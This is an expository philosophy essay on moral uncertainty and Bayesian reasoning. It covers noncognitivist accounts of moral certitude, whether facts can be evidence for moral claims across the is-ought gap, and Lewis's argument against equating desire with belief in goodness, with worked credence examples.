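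Bykvist and Olson (2012), in *Against the Being For Account of Normative Certitude*, argue that these scales don't measure the right things. Being for something is supposed to motivate a person. If Ruth becomes listless and loses interest in blaming anyone, she is less for blaming liars, so by Sepielli's account she is less sure that lying is wrong. But listlessness would not make her less sure that 2 + 2 = 4. If a demon threatened to torture her family unless she was for blaming people who eat meat, she would have an excellent reason to be for it, but no new reason to think that eating meat is wrong. A utilitarian could be certain that murder is wrong but be against blaming murderers because he thinks blame does more harm than good.

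They also object to how Sepielli puts being for on a scale from 0 to 1. Credence has a maximum, certainty, but someone who wants a thing could always want it more. Sepielli borrows the maximum from probability theory, where a claim that covers every possibility has probability 1. Suppose Ruth is for blaming people who eat meat to degree 0.6, and for not blaming them to degree 0.4. She must then be for "blaming or not blaming" to degree 1, so she favours something that will happen whatever she does more than she favours blaming.

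Someone who would rather be happy than unhappy can't like "happy or unhappy" better than "happy", because Jeffrey's rule makes the utility of a disjunction an average of the utilities of its disjuncts. The attitude of being for would have to average in the same way to behave like a desire, but it would have to add up, as credences do, to serve as certitude.

Sepielli could answer that being for is not a preference, and that neither demons nor depression affects it. This would greatly weaken the objections, but it would then be hard to say what makes being for like a desire. Schroeder has suggested treating even factual beliefs as a kind of being for, so that to believe it is raining is to be for acting as if it is raining. This would make it easy to compare Ruth's certainty about lying with her certainty about rain. But Bykvist and Olson point out that the objections about listlessness and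 demons would then apply to beliefs about rain too, and that noncognitivists began from the idea that beliefs and desires are very different states.

### Feeling torn

Makins thinks Smith overlooked a feature of ordinary desires. Psychologists used to measure attitudes on a single line from negative to positive. In 1972 K. J. Kaplan proposed measuring the positive and negative parts separately, so that someone who feels strongly both ways could be distinguished from someone who doesn't feel much at all. Makins suggests that moral doubt is this kind of *ambivalence*. A person is more ambivalent when her conflicting motives are stronger or more evenly balanced. Ruth's sympathy for animals might conflict with her loyalty to a family that has eaten a Sunday roast for generations, while she has almost no motive to lie to a colleague.

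Makins takes his main example from Jean-Paul Sartre. During the Second World War, a student of Sartre's had to choose between leaving to join the Free French Forces and staying with his mother, who had no other surviving child. Makins argues that the student was quite certain he wanted to do each of these things, so his trouble was not uncertainty about his desires. In Makins's view, the student was "torn", unlike someone wondering about tomorrow's weather.

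Psychological studies give this account some support. People who are more ambivalent about food, smoking or recreational drugs are less likely to act on their attitudes, and we would expect the same of people who are less sure of a moral judgement. But people can be torn without being unsure. A woman might have no doubt that she must report her brother for a serious crime and still be in anguish about it. Makins counts people as ambivalent even when one side clearly outweighs the other, so his account wrongly implies that she has considerable moral doubt. The student, besides being torn, may have been unsure which of his two loyalties mattered more.

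This account leaves a Bayesian less to work with than any other noncognitivist account. Makins doesn't offer an exact measure of ambivalence, and nothing in his definition makes it obey the rules of probability. He discusses an imaginary person with credence 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in a rival theory, and replies that hardly anyone except a few moral philosophers thinks this way. If he is right, Ruth normally has no moral credences to conditionalize when she thinks about meat. *Moral uncertainty, noncognitivism, and the multi‐objective story* (2022) also compares moral uncertainty to a conflict of aims, in this case a decision with several moral objectives. According to the paper, noncognitivists had not yet given a completely satisfactory account of such uncertainty.

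### Certitude as willingness to bet

In his 2018 paper, Ridge argues that noncognitivists were wrong to accept the terms of Smith's challenge. Many philosophers explain a person's credence in a claim by how much she would be willing to risk on it. This willingness is a fact about how her whole mind works, and it doesn't require a particular attitude to have an extra scale. Noncognitivists can therefore give the same explanation.

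Ridge uses "bet" broadly, so that someone who crosses the road at a red light is betting that the drivers will stop. To bet on a moral claim, a person needs a belief that connects the claim with something she cares about. Suppose Ruth believed in karma and thought that committing a grave wrong would reduce her happiness in her next life by 10 units. If she would eat a steak only when it was worth more than 6 units to her now, her credence that eating meat is gravely wrong would be 0.6. For people who don't believe in karma, Ridge thinks caring about doing the right thing can be enough.

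This also explains some of the ways certitude affects choice. In Ridge's example, Jones thinks a particular pleasure and a particular achievement are equally valuable if they are valuable at all. His credence is 0.9 that pleasure is good and 0.7 that achievement is. If Jones has even a mild desire to do whatever is best, he will choose the pleasure, because choosing the achievement carries a greater risk of missing what is best.

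The proposal depends on *quasi-realism*, a form of noncognitivism meant to justify ordinary talk of moral truth and moral belief. Its defenders must first solve the Frege–Geach problem, which concerns moral claims that appear inside longer sentences, as in Ruth's belief "if eating meat is wrong, I will suffer for it". The betting test also has a flaw that affects factual claims, because offering a bet can change the credence it is meant to measure. Ridge thinks it very unlikely that he will bang his head against a wall in the next minute, but he would think it more likely if he believed he would be paid for doing so. He replies that this is equally a problem for cognitivists.

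If Ridge is right, moral Bayesianism may not need the cognitivism that Vallinder assumed. Ridge points out that the usual betting argument is practical, and he thinks it works just as well if moral judgements don't represent anything. The accuracy argument is harder to adapt. A quasi-realist who says "it is true that eating meat is wrong" may mean no more than that eating meat is wrong, and it is unclear whether this provides a truth value that a credence could be close to.

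Ridge's solution also narrows the disagreement. On his account, Ruth's judgement guides her bets, serves as a premise in her arguments and should follow the rules of probability, and he is willing to call it a belief. Hume's distinction remains only in the claim that it is a moral belief because part of it is a desire-like state.

### When all the facts are known

A noncognitivist theory can easily leave out moral uncertainty by accident. Schwarz (2024), in *Noncognitivism, 'ought', and uncertainty*, finds this fault in Bob Beddor's 2023 attempt to combine a noncognitivist view of the mind with an ordinary theory of what "ought" means.

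According to a well-known theory by the linguist Angelika Kratzer, "Alice ought to give" is true if she gives in the best of the relevant possible worlds. If there are no objective moral facts, the ranking of worlds could come from the speaker's preferences instead. This seems to turn moral beliefs into beliefs about one's own preferences, which a noncognitivist doesn't want. Beddor avoids this by using the preferences a person actually has, whether or not she has any beliefs about them. Alice believes that she ought to give if, in every situation compatible with her beliefs, giving is the option her actual preferences rank highest.

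Schwarz objects that, on this theory, someone who knows her own beliefs and preferences can never be unsure what she ought to do. Alice knows every relevant fact about the restaurant meal and the bed nets, so only her preferences are left to settle the matter. If she knows that she prefers a world in which she gives, she can see at once that she believes she ought to give, so the theory can't explain her credence of 0.7. It allows her to be morally uncertain only if she is unsure what she currently believes or wants, and she is sure of both.

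Using the shared preferences of everyone in the conversation would make things worse. Alice would then believe that she ought to give whenever giving would best satisfy the group's preferences, given her factual beliefs, even if she had no idea what those preferences were.

Schwarz's hunch is that philosophers should begin with genuine moral beliefs. People would have credences in combinations of factual and moral claims, much as in Vallinder's model, and "ought" would refer to a moral ranking of worlds. Philosophers would then explain how to interpret this model if the real world contains only ordinary facts. This approach gives up noncognitivism about moral judgements but keeps the idea that there are no moral facts. Schwarz doesn't provide the interpretation, and asks whether anyone has tried. Such an interpretation would have to explain what could make it correct for Alice to move her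 credence from 0.7 to 0.8 when there is no moral fact for it to fit.

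## Whether facts can be evidence for what ought to be

Alice knows every relevant fact about her £20 and still has a credence of 0.7 that she must give it away. If there is a moral truth for this credence to match, she needs a way to get closer to it, but she can observe only facts about the world, other people and herself. Many philosophers think no such fact could support a conclusion about what she ought to do.

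### Hume's claim and Prior's puzzle

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume complained that writers on morality start with claims about what *is*, such as that God exists, and then slip into claims about what *ought* to be. It seemed "altogether inconceivable" to him that the second kind of claim could be deduced from the first, since the two are entirely different. On the usual reading, he meant that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from premises only about what is. For example, the fact that a beggar is cold doesn't imply that anyone ought to give him a coat. That conclusion needs a further premise that already contains an "ought", such as that people ought to help those who are cold.

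In 1960 the logician Arthur Prior published a puzzle about the claim that non-moral premises never imply a moral conclusion. Magnus and Mandle (2014), in *What kind of is-ought gap is there*, explain it with one of his examples. Let E be "tea-drinking is common in England" and H be "all New Zealanders ought to be shot". E implies "E or H", because an "or" statement is true whenever either part is. If "E or H" is a moral claim, then a non-moral fact implies a moral claim. If it isn't, then two non-moral premises, "E or H" and "not E", together imply H, which is a moral claim.

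The first inference is not a serious problem. As Magnus and Mandle point out, we could replace H with any sentence, including "it is never permissible to shoot a New Zealander", and the argument would still be valid. So someone who accepts "E or H" because of E has learned nothing about how to treat New Zealanders.

Credences show why nobody could use the second inference to learn H. Someone might have credence 0.95 in E and 0.01 in H, and regard them as unrelated. Her credence in "E or H" is then about 0.95, nearly all of it due to E. If she learns that E is false, her credence in "E or H" falls to 0.01, so she can't be confident of both premises, "E or H" and "not E". She could be confident of both only if she already had some reason to expect H to be true if E was false.

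### From deduction to evidence

Even if we can't deduce an "ought" from an "is", facts could still support moral claims in weaker ways. A doctor who sees a positive test can't deduce that her patient has cancer, but she should still raise her credence that he does, say from 0.02 to 0.16. Similarly, perhaps no fact implies that slavery is wrong, but some facts make that claim more probable.

Qu's *Laying Down Hume's Law* argues that Hume meant to rule out probable arguments from "is" to "ought" as well as deductive ones. In the eighteenth century "deduction" could mean any kind of argument, and Hume himself used "deduce" for drawing general conclusions from particular observations. He also took his passage to show that reason doesn't discover vice and virtue, and he counted probable reasoning as part of reason. In Qu's reconstruction, which draws on Hume's treatment of induction, all probable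 reasoning assumes that what we haven't observed resembles what we have. Because "ought" claims are entirely different from "is" claims, no observation of what is can make them probable.

A coloured line on a test strip can be evidence of a tumour even though it looks nothing like one. Qu accepts that evidence needn't resemble what it supports, but argues that people must establish a connection between two unlike things before they can extend it to new cases. This is a serious problem for moral evidence. Doctors can find out how often a cancer test is right by comparing its results with biopsies. Nobody can check thoughtful people's moral judgments this way, because there is no collection of acts whose wrongness has been confirmed independently of such judgments. Magnus and Mandle quote a similar argument from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. If someone tries to generalise from past cases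 in which another person was in pain and she had a duty to help, she must first assume that she had a duty in those cases, which is a moral assumption.

### A prior that keeps facts and values apart

*Desire-as-belief revisited* (Bradley and List, 2009) describes a prior on which factual evidence never bears on values. The paper treats each possible world as a pair (f, v). The factual state f might contain all the physical facts, and the evaluative state v might contain all the truths about what is good or ought to be.

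Many philosophers would object that the facts settle the evaluative state, because two situations can't differ morally unless they also differ in some ordinary fact. Bradley and List reply that people don't know which moral theory is correct, so for all a person knows, the same facts could go with any of several evaluative states.

Now suppose that her credence in each pair is the product of her credences in its two parts:

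Cr(f, v) = Cr(f) × Cr(v)

Let E be a purely factual claim, which is true in certain factual states whatever the evaluative state is. Let H be a purely evaluative claim, true in certain evaluative states whatever the facts are. To find her credence that both are true, we add up the products for every pair in which f makes E true and v makes H true. The sum factorises:

Cr(E and H) = Cr(E) × Cr(H)

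If she learns E and conditionalizes, then, as long as Cr(E) was above 0,

new Cr(H) = Cr(E and H) / Cr(E) = Cr(H)

Her credence in H hasn't changed. This holds for any factual claim E, from a single observation to the complete history of the universe. The same calculation with E and H swapped shows that learning a purely evaluative claim wouldn't change her credence in any factual claim.

This proof does not affect most everyday moral reasoning, because most moral judgements depend partly on facts. Ballivian (2020), in *Can Moral Beliefs be Supported by Observation?*, considers the claim that it is wrong to eat animals raised in factory farms. Evidence that these farms cause immense suffering supports the claim, but only by supporting a factual premise. Suppose Ruth has credence 0.6 in the principle that it is wrong to eat animals raised in great suffering, and an independent credence of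 0.5 that factory farms cause such suffering. If she can think of no other objection to factory farms, her credence that it is wrong to eat animals from them is 0.3. If a visit to a farm then makes her certain about the suffering, that credence rises to 0.6, but her credence in the principle does not change.

### The wrongness of slavery

To test whether a fact can support a principle, we need a moral question that remains open after the ordinary facts are in. Martin knows how slaves live, what slavery does to an economy and everything else of that sort, and his credence in H, "slavery is wrong", is 0.5. He then learns E, that people who reflect on slavery at length condemn it. He thinks E has probability 0.8 if slavery is wrong and 0.4 if it isn't. His credence in H should rise to

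(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) ≈ 0.67

Clara also starts with a credence of 0.5 in H. But she thinks that long reflection only brings out what people absorbed as children, so she gives E a probability of 0.6 whether or not slavery is wrong. When she learns E, her credence in H stays at 0.5.

Before they learned E, their credences were:

| Possibility | Martin | Clara |
|---|---|---|
| Slavery is wrong, and reflective people condemn it | 0.4 | 0.3 |
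| Slavery is wrong, and they don't condemn it | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Slavery isn't wrong, and reflective people condemn it | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Slavery isn't wrong, and they don't condemn it | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Both columns give H a credence of 0.5 and E a credence of 0.6, so Martin and Clara agreed about the fact and the value and disagreed only about how the two are related. H and E are independent in Clara's column but not in Martin's, and both columns obey the rules of probability. The is-ought gap therefore becomes a question about priors, namely what justifies Martin in linking E to H.

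Martin could say that reflective people usually get moral questions right. Qu considers a similar defence of Hume, who called celibacy, fasting and other "monkish virtues" vices because they harm and displease people. Hume seems to be deriving an "ought" from an "is", but on Qu's reading he relies on the moral premise that harmful and displeasing traits are vices. A defender might try to derive that premise from the way people use the word "vice", but Qu answers that this assumes people generally get morality right, which is itself a moral claim. Martin makes the same assumption when he assigns his likelihoods.

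Clara's prior isn't neutral, though. Suppose she comes to give a 0.3 chance to the theory that an act is wrong exactly when people who reflect at length condemn it, and keeps her old view with the remaining 0.7. The probability of E if slavery is wrong is now 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.72. If slavery isn't wrong, it is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. Learning E should then raise her credence in H from 0.5 to about 0.63. So unless opposing links cancel out, her beliefs about facts and values can be completely independent only if she is certain that every theory connecting them is false, which is a bold view for someone who is otherwise unsure about morality.

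*Can We Naturalize Moral Epistemology?*, an essay about which values an advanced AI should have, recommends studying whether people would converge on the same moral views after hearing many arguments. It treats this as a psychological question, separate from whether there is a real moral truth. A moral realist and an antirealist could both predict that everyone would converge, but disagree about whether the resulting views would be true. They would then agree about the evidence but not about how it bears on the moral claim, so no amount of psychology would settle their dispute. The essay also considers a realist who says that people wouldn't converge on her view but should, because it is right. It replies that if she has no broadly convincing argument, she is hard to tell apart from someone who simply imposes her own values. That is a good reason not to give her power over other people, but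 it doesn't show that she is wrong about what the evidence supports.

### Measuring the reliability of moral beliefs

If Martin could observe how often people's moral beliefs are true, he wouldn't have to guess the likelihoods. Sinhababu argues in *The reliable route from nonmoral evidence to moral conclusions* that this can be done without moral assumptions. Psychologists would first sort the mental processes that produce beliefs, such as vision and wishful thinking, by how they work. They would then measure each process's *truth ratio*, the proportion of the beliefs it produces that are true. Finally, everyone would adjust their credence in a moral claim according to the truth ratio of the process that led them to believe it.

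For the second step, Sinhababu suggests checking the same process on questions that aren't moral, because counting true moral beliefs would assume the answers. When people place numbers on a line, they often put one million halfway between a thousand and a billion, although it belongs very close to the thousand. In a survey by William Desvousges and colleagues, the median amount people said they would pay to save seabirds from an oil spill was $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. If the same confusion about large numbers causes both mistakes, we shouldn't treat people's indifference to the number of birds as a sign that the number doesn't matter.

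Sinhababu's other method is to look for contradictions. In the past many people believed that genocide was permissible, and most educated people today believe it isn't. One of these beliefs must be wrong, so a process that produced both has made mistakes, whichever belief is true. If it produced equal numbers of each, it was right only half the time, which is no better than chance.

He illustrates where these methods might lead. Introspection is very reliable about simple features of experience, such as how loud a sound seems. Some philosophers think people can also learn by introspection that pleasure is good. If these philosophers are right, and if all other basic moral beliefs come from emotions that lead people to contradict one another, then we should trust the belief that pleasure is good and distrust the rest. The result would be hedonism, the view that only pleasure is good in itself.

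These methods are better at weakening moral beliefs than at supporting them. Contradictions and insensitivity to numbers give us reason to discount a judgement even if we don't know any moral truths. To support hedonism, however, Sinhababu has to assume that because introspection has been accurate about loudness, it will also be accurate about goodness. An error theorist can accept that it has been accurate about loudness but say that it is wrong whenever it reports that something is good.

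Sinhababu compares this critic to someone who trusted Galileo's telescope to show distant ships but not the moons of Jupiter. In 1676 Ole Rømer observed one of those moons through a telescope and estimated the speed of light to within 30% of its true value, centuries before spacecraft could confirm what telescopes showed. Astronomers would have learned very little if they had waited for such independent confirmation.

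But astronomers had a reason to extend their trust, because light reaches a telescope from a moon the same way it does from a ship. To extend our trust in introspection, we would need to know that goodness is a feature of experience as loudness is, and the error theorist denies this. Sinhababu mentions a process that may reliably detect human beings but also make people believe in gods. He concedes that his method would go wrong in such a case, but he thinks people who rely on induction will be right more often than wrong. This puts some pressure on Clara to explain why any process she trusts everywhere else should fail when the subject is morality.

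Even with an accurate truth ratio, we need a prior to work out a credence. Sinhababu describes an urn with 99 red marbles and one green one, in light so dim that people see the right colour only 90% of the time. If a marble looks green, the probability that it is green is only about 0.08, because green marbles are rare. Similarly, a 90% reliable moral sense wouldn't justify a credence of 0.9 in a moral claim that was very improbable to begin with.

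### Moral intuitions and what explains them

In *A Refutation of Hume's Law*, Friedman starts from the idea that people have a moral sense that is imperfect, as sight and hearing are. He doesn't claim to have derived an "ought" from an "is", but thinks someone could if the right facts turned out to be true. One such fact is that people have certain moral intuitions, which can be counted and compared like other data.

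Suppose a person has probability 0.6 of finding slavery intuitively wrong if it is wrong, and 0.4 if it isn't. One person's intuition should then raise a credence from 0.5 to 0.6. If ten people reach the same intuition independently, their intuitions together multiply the odds by 1.5^10, or about 58, which raises the credence from 0.5 to 0.98. If all ten learned it from one teacher, it counts only once. And if the teacher would have taught them the same thing whether or not slavery was wrong, their agreement is no evidence.

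The philosopher Gilbert Harman argued in *The Nature of Morality* (1977) that we can explain all moral intuitions without assuming that they are true. He imagined a woman who turns a corner, sees children pour petrol on a cat and set it alight, and immediately judges that this is wrong. What the children did, her upbringing and her feelings about cruelty are enough to explain her judgement. Harman contrasted her with a physicist who sees a trail in a cloud chamber and thinks "there goes a proton", because a real proton is part of the best explanation of what the physicist saw. In Bayesian terms, Harman's challenge is that the woman would be equally likely to make her judgement whether or not the act was wrong.

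Nicholas Sturgeon replied in *Moral Explanations* (1985) that people often use moral facts to explain things. One of his examples is the widespread opposition to slavery that arose in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, mainly in Britain, France and English- and French-speaking North America. Slavery was far older, but a standard explanation for why opposition arose then and there is that slavery in the British and French colonies, and later in the United States, was much *worse* than earlier forms. Sinhababu mentions a similar argument by David Brink, that the injustice of apartheid helps explain protests and the regime's instability.

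Sturgeon also answered Harman's claim that the woman would have made the same judgement even if the children's act hadn't been wrong. He argued that for the act not to be wrong, it would have had to differ in some ordinary way. For example, the children might not have been hurting an animal for fun. In that case, the woman wouldn't have condemned it.

Sturgeon is right that an act can't easily lose its wrongness while everything else about it stays the same. But he assumes that hurting animals for fun is what makes the act wrong. Martin isn't entitled to assume that cruelty is what made slavery wrong, because the possibility under consideration is that slavery was exactly as cruel as history shows and yet wasn't wrong. If that were so, people with ordinary sympathies would have opposed slavery just as strongly. Their opposition is good evidence that slavery was cruel, but it is evidence that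 slavery was wrong only for someone who already connects wrongness with cruelty or with people's sympathies.

Sturgeon thought it unfair to ask moral thinkers to give up all their moral assumptions at once and still learn something moral from the facts. A physicist who gave up every assumption about particles would learn nothing about them from a trail in a cloud chamber either.

### Moral claims as evidence for facts

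Harman asked whether moral facts explain ordinary ones. Diggin's *Ethical Evidence* starts from the reverse, that ordinary facts explain moral ones. Diggin was looking after a friend's two children, Emily and Spencer, when Emily ran out of the kitchen and complained that Spencer hadn't cut the cake fairly. Diggin believed her and concluded, using her moral claim as evidence, that Spencer had cut the cake unevenly.

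Diggin isn't defending wishful thinking, in which someone believes a thing because it would be good if it were true. He argues that his inference is legitimate on four assumptions that nearly all philosophers of ethics accept:

- Moral claims can be true or false, at least in some minimal sense.
- Whether a particular moral claim is true varies systematically with ordinary facts.
- People have some justified beliefs about how the two vary together.
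- Some explanation connects the moral facts with the ordinary ones.

Suppose Diggin's credence that the cut was uneven is 0.2. He thinks an uneven cut would be unfair with probability 0.9, and an even one with probability 0.05 (perhaps one child had missed lunch). His credence that the cut was unfair is therefore 0.22. If he then learns that it was unfair, he should raise his credence that it was uneven to about 0.82.

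Evidence works in both directions. If H makes E more probable, then E makes H more probable, and by the same factor, because

Cr(H given E) / Cr(H) = Cr(E given H) / Cr(E)

If Diggin had instead seen the uneven slices, his credence that the cut was unfair should have risen from 0.22 to 0.9. So anyone who accepts his inference from unfairness to unevenness must also accept that a fact can be evidence for a moral claim.

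The philosophers Alex Barber, John Basl and Christian Coons doubt that anyone can gain knowledge of the facts in this way. In one of their examples, a person reasons that she ought to get out of bed, that she ought not to if there is a bomb under it that her weight is holding down, and that there is therefore no such bomb. The argument is valid, but it should reassure nobody, because a person who thinks she ought to get up already assumes that there is no bomb. They suspect that all arguments from moral claims to facts are like this. Diggin replies that testimony is an exception, since he only needed to trust Emily, who had to see the slices before she could call the cut unfair.

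His reply seems right, but it supports particular moral judgements rather than basic principles. The figure of 0.9 rests on the moral principle that it is usually unfair to cut a cake unevenly for two children, which falls under his assumption that people have some justified beliefs about how moral and ordinary facts vary together. A person with no view about fairness could not learn whether the cut was unfair by looking at the slices. She could come to accept the principle if a friend whose moral judgement she trusted called several uneven cuts unfair, but she would then be relying on that trust, as Martin relies on his trust in reflective people.

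### The comparison with induction

Every attempt to support a moral principle with facts has so far needed an assumption that facts alone can't establish. Hume found the same gap in reasoning about the future. No amount of past experience implies that the sun will rise tomorrow, and anyone who replies that experience has been a good guide so far is using past experience to justify relying on it.

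The similarity can be stated exactly in terms of priors. Suppose a castaway is about to see two birds, each of which will be green or some other colour. On one prior, he gives each of the four possible sequences a credence of 1/4. After he sees that the first bird is green, his credence that the second will be green is still 1/2. If he extended this prior to a hundred birds and the first ninety-nine were green, his credence that the last would be green would still be 1/2. On another prior, he gives 1/3 to both birds being green, 1/3 to neither, and 1/6 to each mixed sequence. Seeing that the first bird is green then raises his credence that the second will be green from 1/2 to 2/3.

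The first prior treats the past and the future as independent, just as Clara's treats facts and values. The second links them, as Martin's does, and even gives the same answer, 0.67. The first prior breaks no rule of probability, and nobody can deduce that it is mistaken, but everyone thinks it would be foolish to live by it. So we can't reject Martin's link between facts and values just because he can't deduce it from anything.

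Magnus and Mandle compare moral reasoning with scientific reasoning to argue that moral reasoning doesn't logically have to involve an is-ought gap. A chemist who melts one sample of bismuth will conclude that all bismuth melts at that temperature, but she won't draw the same conclusion about wax, because it is a variable mixture. She could write down a premise, that all samples of an element have the same melting point, or she could treat the step from one sample to all as a rule of good chemical reasoning. Either way, she would be wrong if bismuth varied. Likewise, someone who sees Nate about to walk into a pit can conclude "I ought to warn him" directly, or can first add the premise that people ought to warn others about pits. Only the second version contains a gap that a moral premise has to fill. Magnus and Mandle think the choice is practical, since spelling out the premise helps when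 people disagree but wastes time when Nate is about to fall.

The assumption that links facts to a conclusion can be a premise, a rule or, for a Bayesian, part of the likelihoods. Where it sits doesn't tell us whether it is true, but induction has an advantage here because its predictions can fail. A chemist who generalises wrongly from one sample of wax will soon find out when she melts a second. A castaway who expects a pink bird after a hundred green ones can check the colour of the next. Such failures don't prove that induction will keep working, but they do help people choose between ways of generalising. Someone who links facts to the wrong moral conclusions gets no comparable test, because she can check those conclusions only against other moral judgements.

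Martin might meet Edmund, who thinks that long reflection corrupts people's natural moral sense. Edmund gives E a probability of 0.4 if slavery is wrong and 0.8 if it isn't. When they both learn that reflective people condemn slavery, Martin's credence in H rises from 0.5 to 0.67 and Edmund's falls to 0.33. If they then learn that two more groups of reflective people independently reached the same view, Martin's credence rises to 0.89 and Edmund's falls to 0.11. Both have conditionalized correctly, but the same evidence has moved their credences apart. Most people will call Edmund's link absurd, and they are probably right, but they are relying on their own moral judgement. Martin can therefore compare moral reasoning with induction to answer the charge that all such links are illegitimate, but the comparison doesn't give him a way to show Edmund that Martin's link is better.

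### Does reward cross the gap?

Wentworth and Lorell ask how people could learn about their own values from experience. They answer that reward is the evidence, and claim in their post's title that it bridges the is-ought gap.

This answers their puzzle but not Hume's. It is a fact about the diner that she enjoyed her escamoles, and another that they are good by her values. A psychologist could report the second fact without recommending escamoles to anyone, so the inference goes from one "is" to another. It may be hard, because nobody can observe values directly, but a doctor who infers a tumour from a test result also makes a hard inference from one fact to another.

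The word "good" makes it easy to miss the gap between what a person values and what she ought to do. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015) points out that "A is good" can mean that A is objectively good, or that A satisfies a particular person's desires. For a subjectivist who accepts only the second meaning, a discovery about what someone values is already a discovery about what is good for that person to pursue, and reward can be evidence for it. But this inference depends on subjectivism, which the subjectivist can't have learned from reward. Anyone who isn't a subjectivist needs a separate premise linking what a person values to what she ought to do.

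The mathematician's delight at finishing a proof raised her credence that she values proving theorems from 0.5 to 0.75. Suppose she assigns probability 0.8 to the claim that she ought to make proving theorems her life's work if she values it, and 0.4 if she doesn't. Her credence in that claim then rises from 0.6 to 0.7. If she thinks her values have no bearing on what she ought to do, the delight doesn't change that credence.

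The mathematician's link seems reasonable for a choice of career. But a man who loves torturing animals could use the same numbers, and his pleasure would be evidence that he ought to go on doing it. Nearly everyone would allow the mathematician this link but refuse it to him, because they already believe that cruelty is wrong, and they didn't learn that from his rewards.

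## Whether desire can equal belief in goodness

Alice could have credence 0.7 that she must give away her £20 yet hardly want to. Desire-as-Belief is the thesis that a rational person desires each thing exactly as strongly as she believes it to be good. If this is true, evidence that changes how strongly she believes something is good changes her desire for it by the same amount.

In 1988, David Lewis stated Desire-as-Belief, the thesis that desire can equal belief in goodness, to refute it. In *Desire as belief II* (1996, reprinted 1999), Lewis reads Hume as saying that people's actions serve their values according to their credences. Lewis's opponent thinks some beliefs bring desires with them, so someone who believes it would be good to help an old lady across the road must want to help her. Lewis argued that nobody could satisfy Desire-as-Belief and keep learning from evidence as Bayesians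 recommend.

### The equation

Lewis wrote the thesis as an equation that holds for every proposition A:

V(A) = Cr(A is good)

V(A) is the *desirability* of A, which in Richard Jeffrey's decision theory is how much a person would welcome the news that A is true. Jeffrey calculated it as an average over possible worlds, in which each world counts in proportion to how probable it is if A is true:

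V(A) = the sum, over all worlds w, of Cr(w given A) × V(w)

Desire can equal belief in goodness only if desirability is on the same scale as credence. In Lewis's simplest version, a thing is either good or not good.

Suppose Nora has heard a rumour that a government minister has resigned. She has credence 1/2 that he has and, independently, credence 1/2 that his resignation would be good. She gives desirability 1 to his resigning if that is good, and 0 if it isn't. The desirability of his resignation is then 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0 = 1/2, which equals her credence that it would be good. So far, she satisfies Desire-as-Belief.

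### Lewis's argument

A friend whom Nora trusts completely then tells her, "Either he's resigned or it would be good if he did." This rules out one of four possibilities, and she conditionalizes:

| Possibility | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| He has resigned, and that is good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| He has resigned, and that isn't good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| He hasn't resigned, but it would be good if he did | 1/4 | 1/3 |
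| He hasn't resigned, and it wouldn't be good if he did | 1/4 | 0 |

Nora's credence that his resignation would be good is now 2/3. But the desirability of his resignation depends only on the two possibilities in which he resigns, and those are still equally probable. Its desirability is therefore still 1/2, so Nora no longer satisfies Desire-as-Belief.

Lewis derived this result in general form in 1996. V* and Cr* are a person's desirabilities and credences after she learns that A is true.

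1. Before she learns A, Desire-as-Belief gives V(A) = Cr(A is good).
2. Afterwards it gives V*(A) = Cr*(A is good), which by conditionalization equals Cr(A is good given A).
3. Learning that A is true doesn't change how desirable A is, so V*(A) = V(A). This premise is called *Invariance*.
4. Therefore Cr(A is good given A) = Cr(A is good).

So A and "A is good" must be probabilistically independent in every state of mind a rational person could reach, because the thesis is supposed to hold in all of them. Nora's credences met this condition before her friend spoke, when both sides of line 4 were 1/2, but not afterwards, when the left side was still 1/2 and the right side was 2/3.

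The argument doesn't depend on these particular numbers. In *Counterfactual desire as belief*, Williams (2010) notes that it works whenever all four possibilities start with nonzero credence, and he thinks a thesis that holds only for people who have ruled one of them out is hardly worth defending. The argument also works against the weaker claim that desire and credence need only be *nearly* equal. If Nora had started with credence 0.1 in the resignation and an independent credence of 0.1 that it would be good, her friend's remark would have raised her credence that it would be good to about 0.53 and left its desirability at 0.1.

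Lewis's original 1988 proof was more complicated because it used Jeffrey's rule for uncertain evidence. Hájek and Pettit explain in *Desire Beyond Belief* (2004) that updating by this rule changes the credence that A is good according to a linear function, but changes the desirability of A according to one linear function divided by another. The two can stay equal only in trivial cases. Arló-Costa, Collins and Levi added another negative result in *Desire-as-Belief Implies Opinionation or Indifference* (1995).

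### Whether Nora could learn this

A defender of the thesis could deny that a rational person ever learns a claim like the friend's. Williams thinks this is the natural reply, because even if all learning is conditionalization, some conditionalizations may not be possible ways of learning. But people do say things like "either he's resigned or he ought to", and the defender would have to explain why nobody could simply believe such a remark as stated.

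Bradley and List show what a defence of this kind can achieve. In their model, where credences about facts and values are independent, Desire-as-Belief and Invariance can both hold for as long as people learn only facts. Lewis's argument then shows only that these three claims can't all be true:

- A rational person's desire for a thing always equals her credence that it is good.
- Learning that a thing is true never changes how much she desires it.
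- Sometimes her credences about whether a thing is true and whether it is good are correlated.

A Humean rejects the equation of desire with credence in goodness, while Bradley and List's model rules out any correlation between factual claims and purely evaluative ones. The model is consistent, but it fits few ordinary desires. If Nora learned that the minister had taken bribes, she would become more confident that his resignation would be good, so the claim that it would be good is partly factual. Bradley and List think the thesis that desire equals belief in goodness is most defensible for complete descriptions of the facts, which nobody has in mind. Their model also prevents factual evidence from changing anyone's credence in purely evaluative claims, which is a serious drawback for anyone who wants to revise values.

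### Whether learning a thing changes its desirability

The remaining option is to give up Invariance. Bradley and Stefánsson argue in *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* that Jeffrey's own theory requires this. Their argument concerns tautologies, such as "either I'll get the job or I won't". A tautology is never news, so Jeffrey set its desirability at 0. By his formula, its desirability is also the average of the desirabilities of getting the job and not getting it, weighted by their probabilities.

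Suppose Nora has applied for a job and thinks she has an even chance of getting it. If hearing that she got it would be worth +10 to her, hearing that she didn't must be worth −10, so that the average is 0. If she becomes 90% confident, good news is worth only +2 and bad news −18. Once she is certain that she got the job, hearing so is worth 0. The desirability of getting the job has therefore changed because she learned that she got it, which contradicts Invariance.

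This fits the idea of news value. Most people are nearly certain they will survive the day, and they wouldn't be excited to hear it confirmed. Bradley and Stefánsson also quote Socrates in Plato's *Symposium*, who says that people desire only what they do not already have. Measuring desire by what a person would give up to bring something about gives a similar result, since Nora would give up nothing for an appointment she already has.

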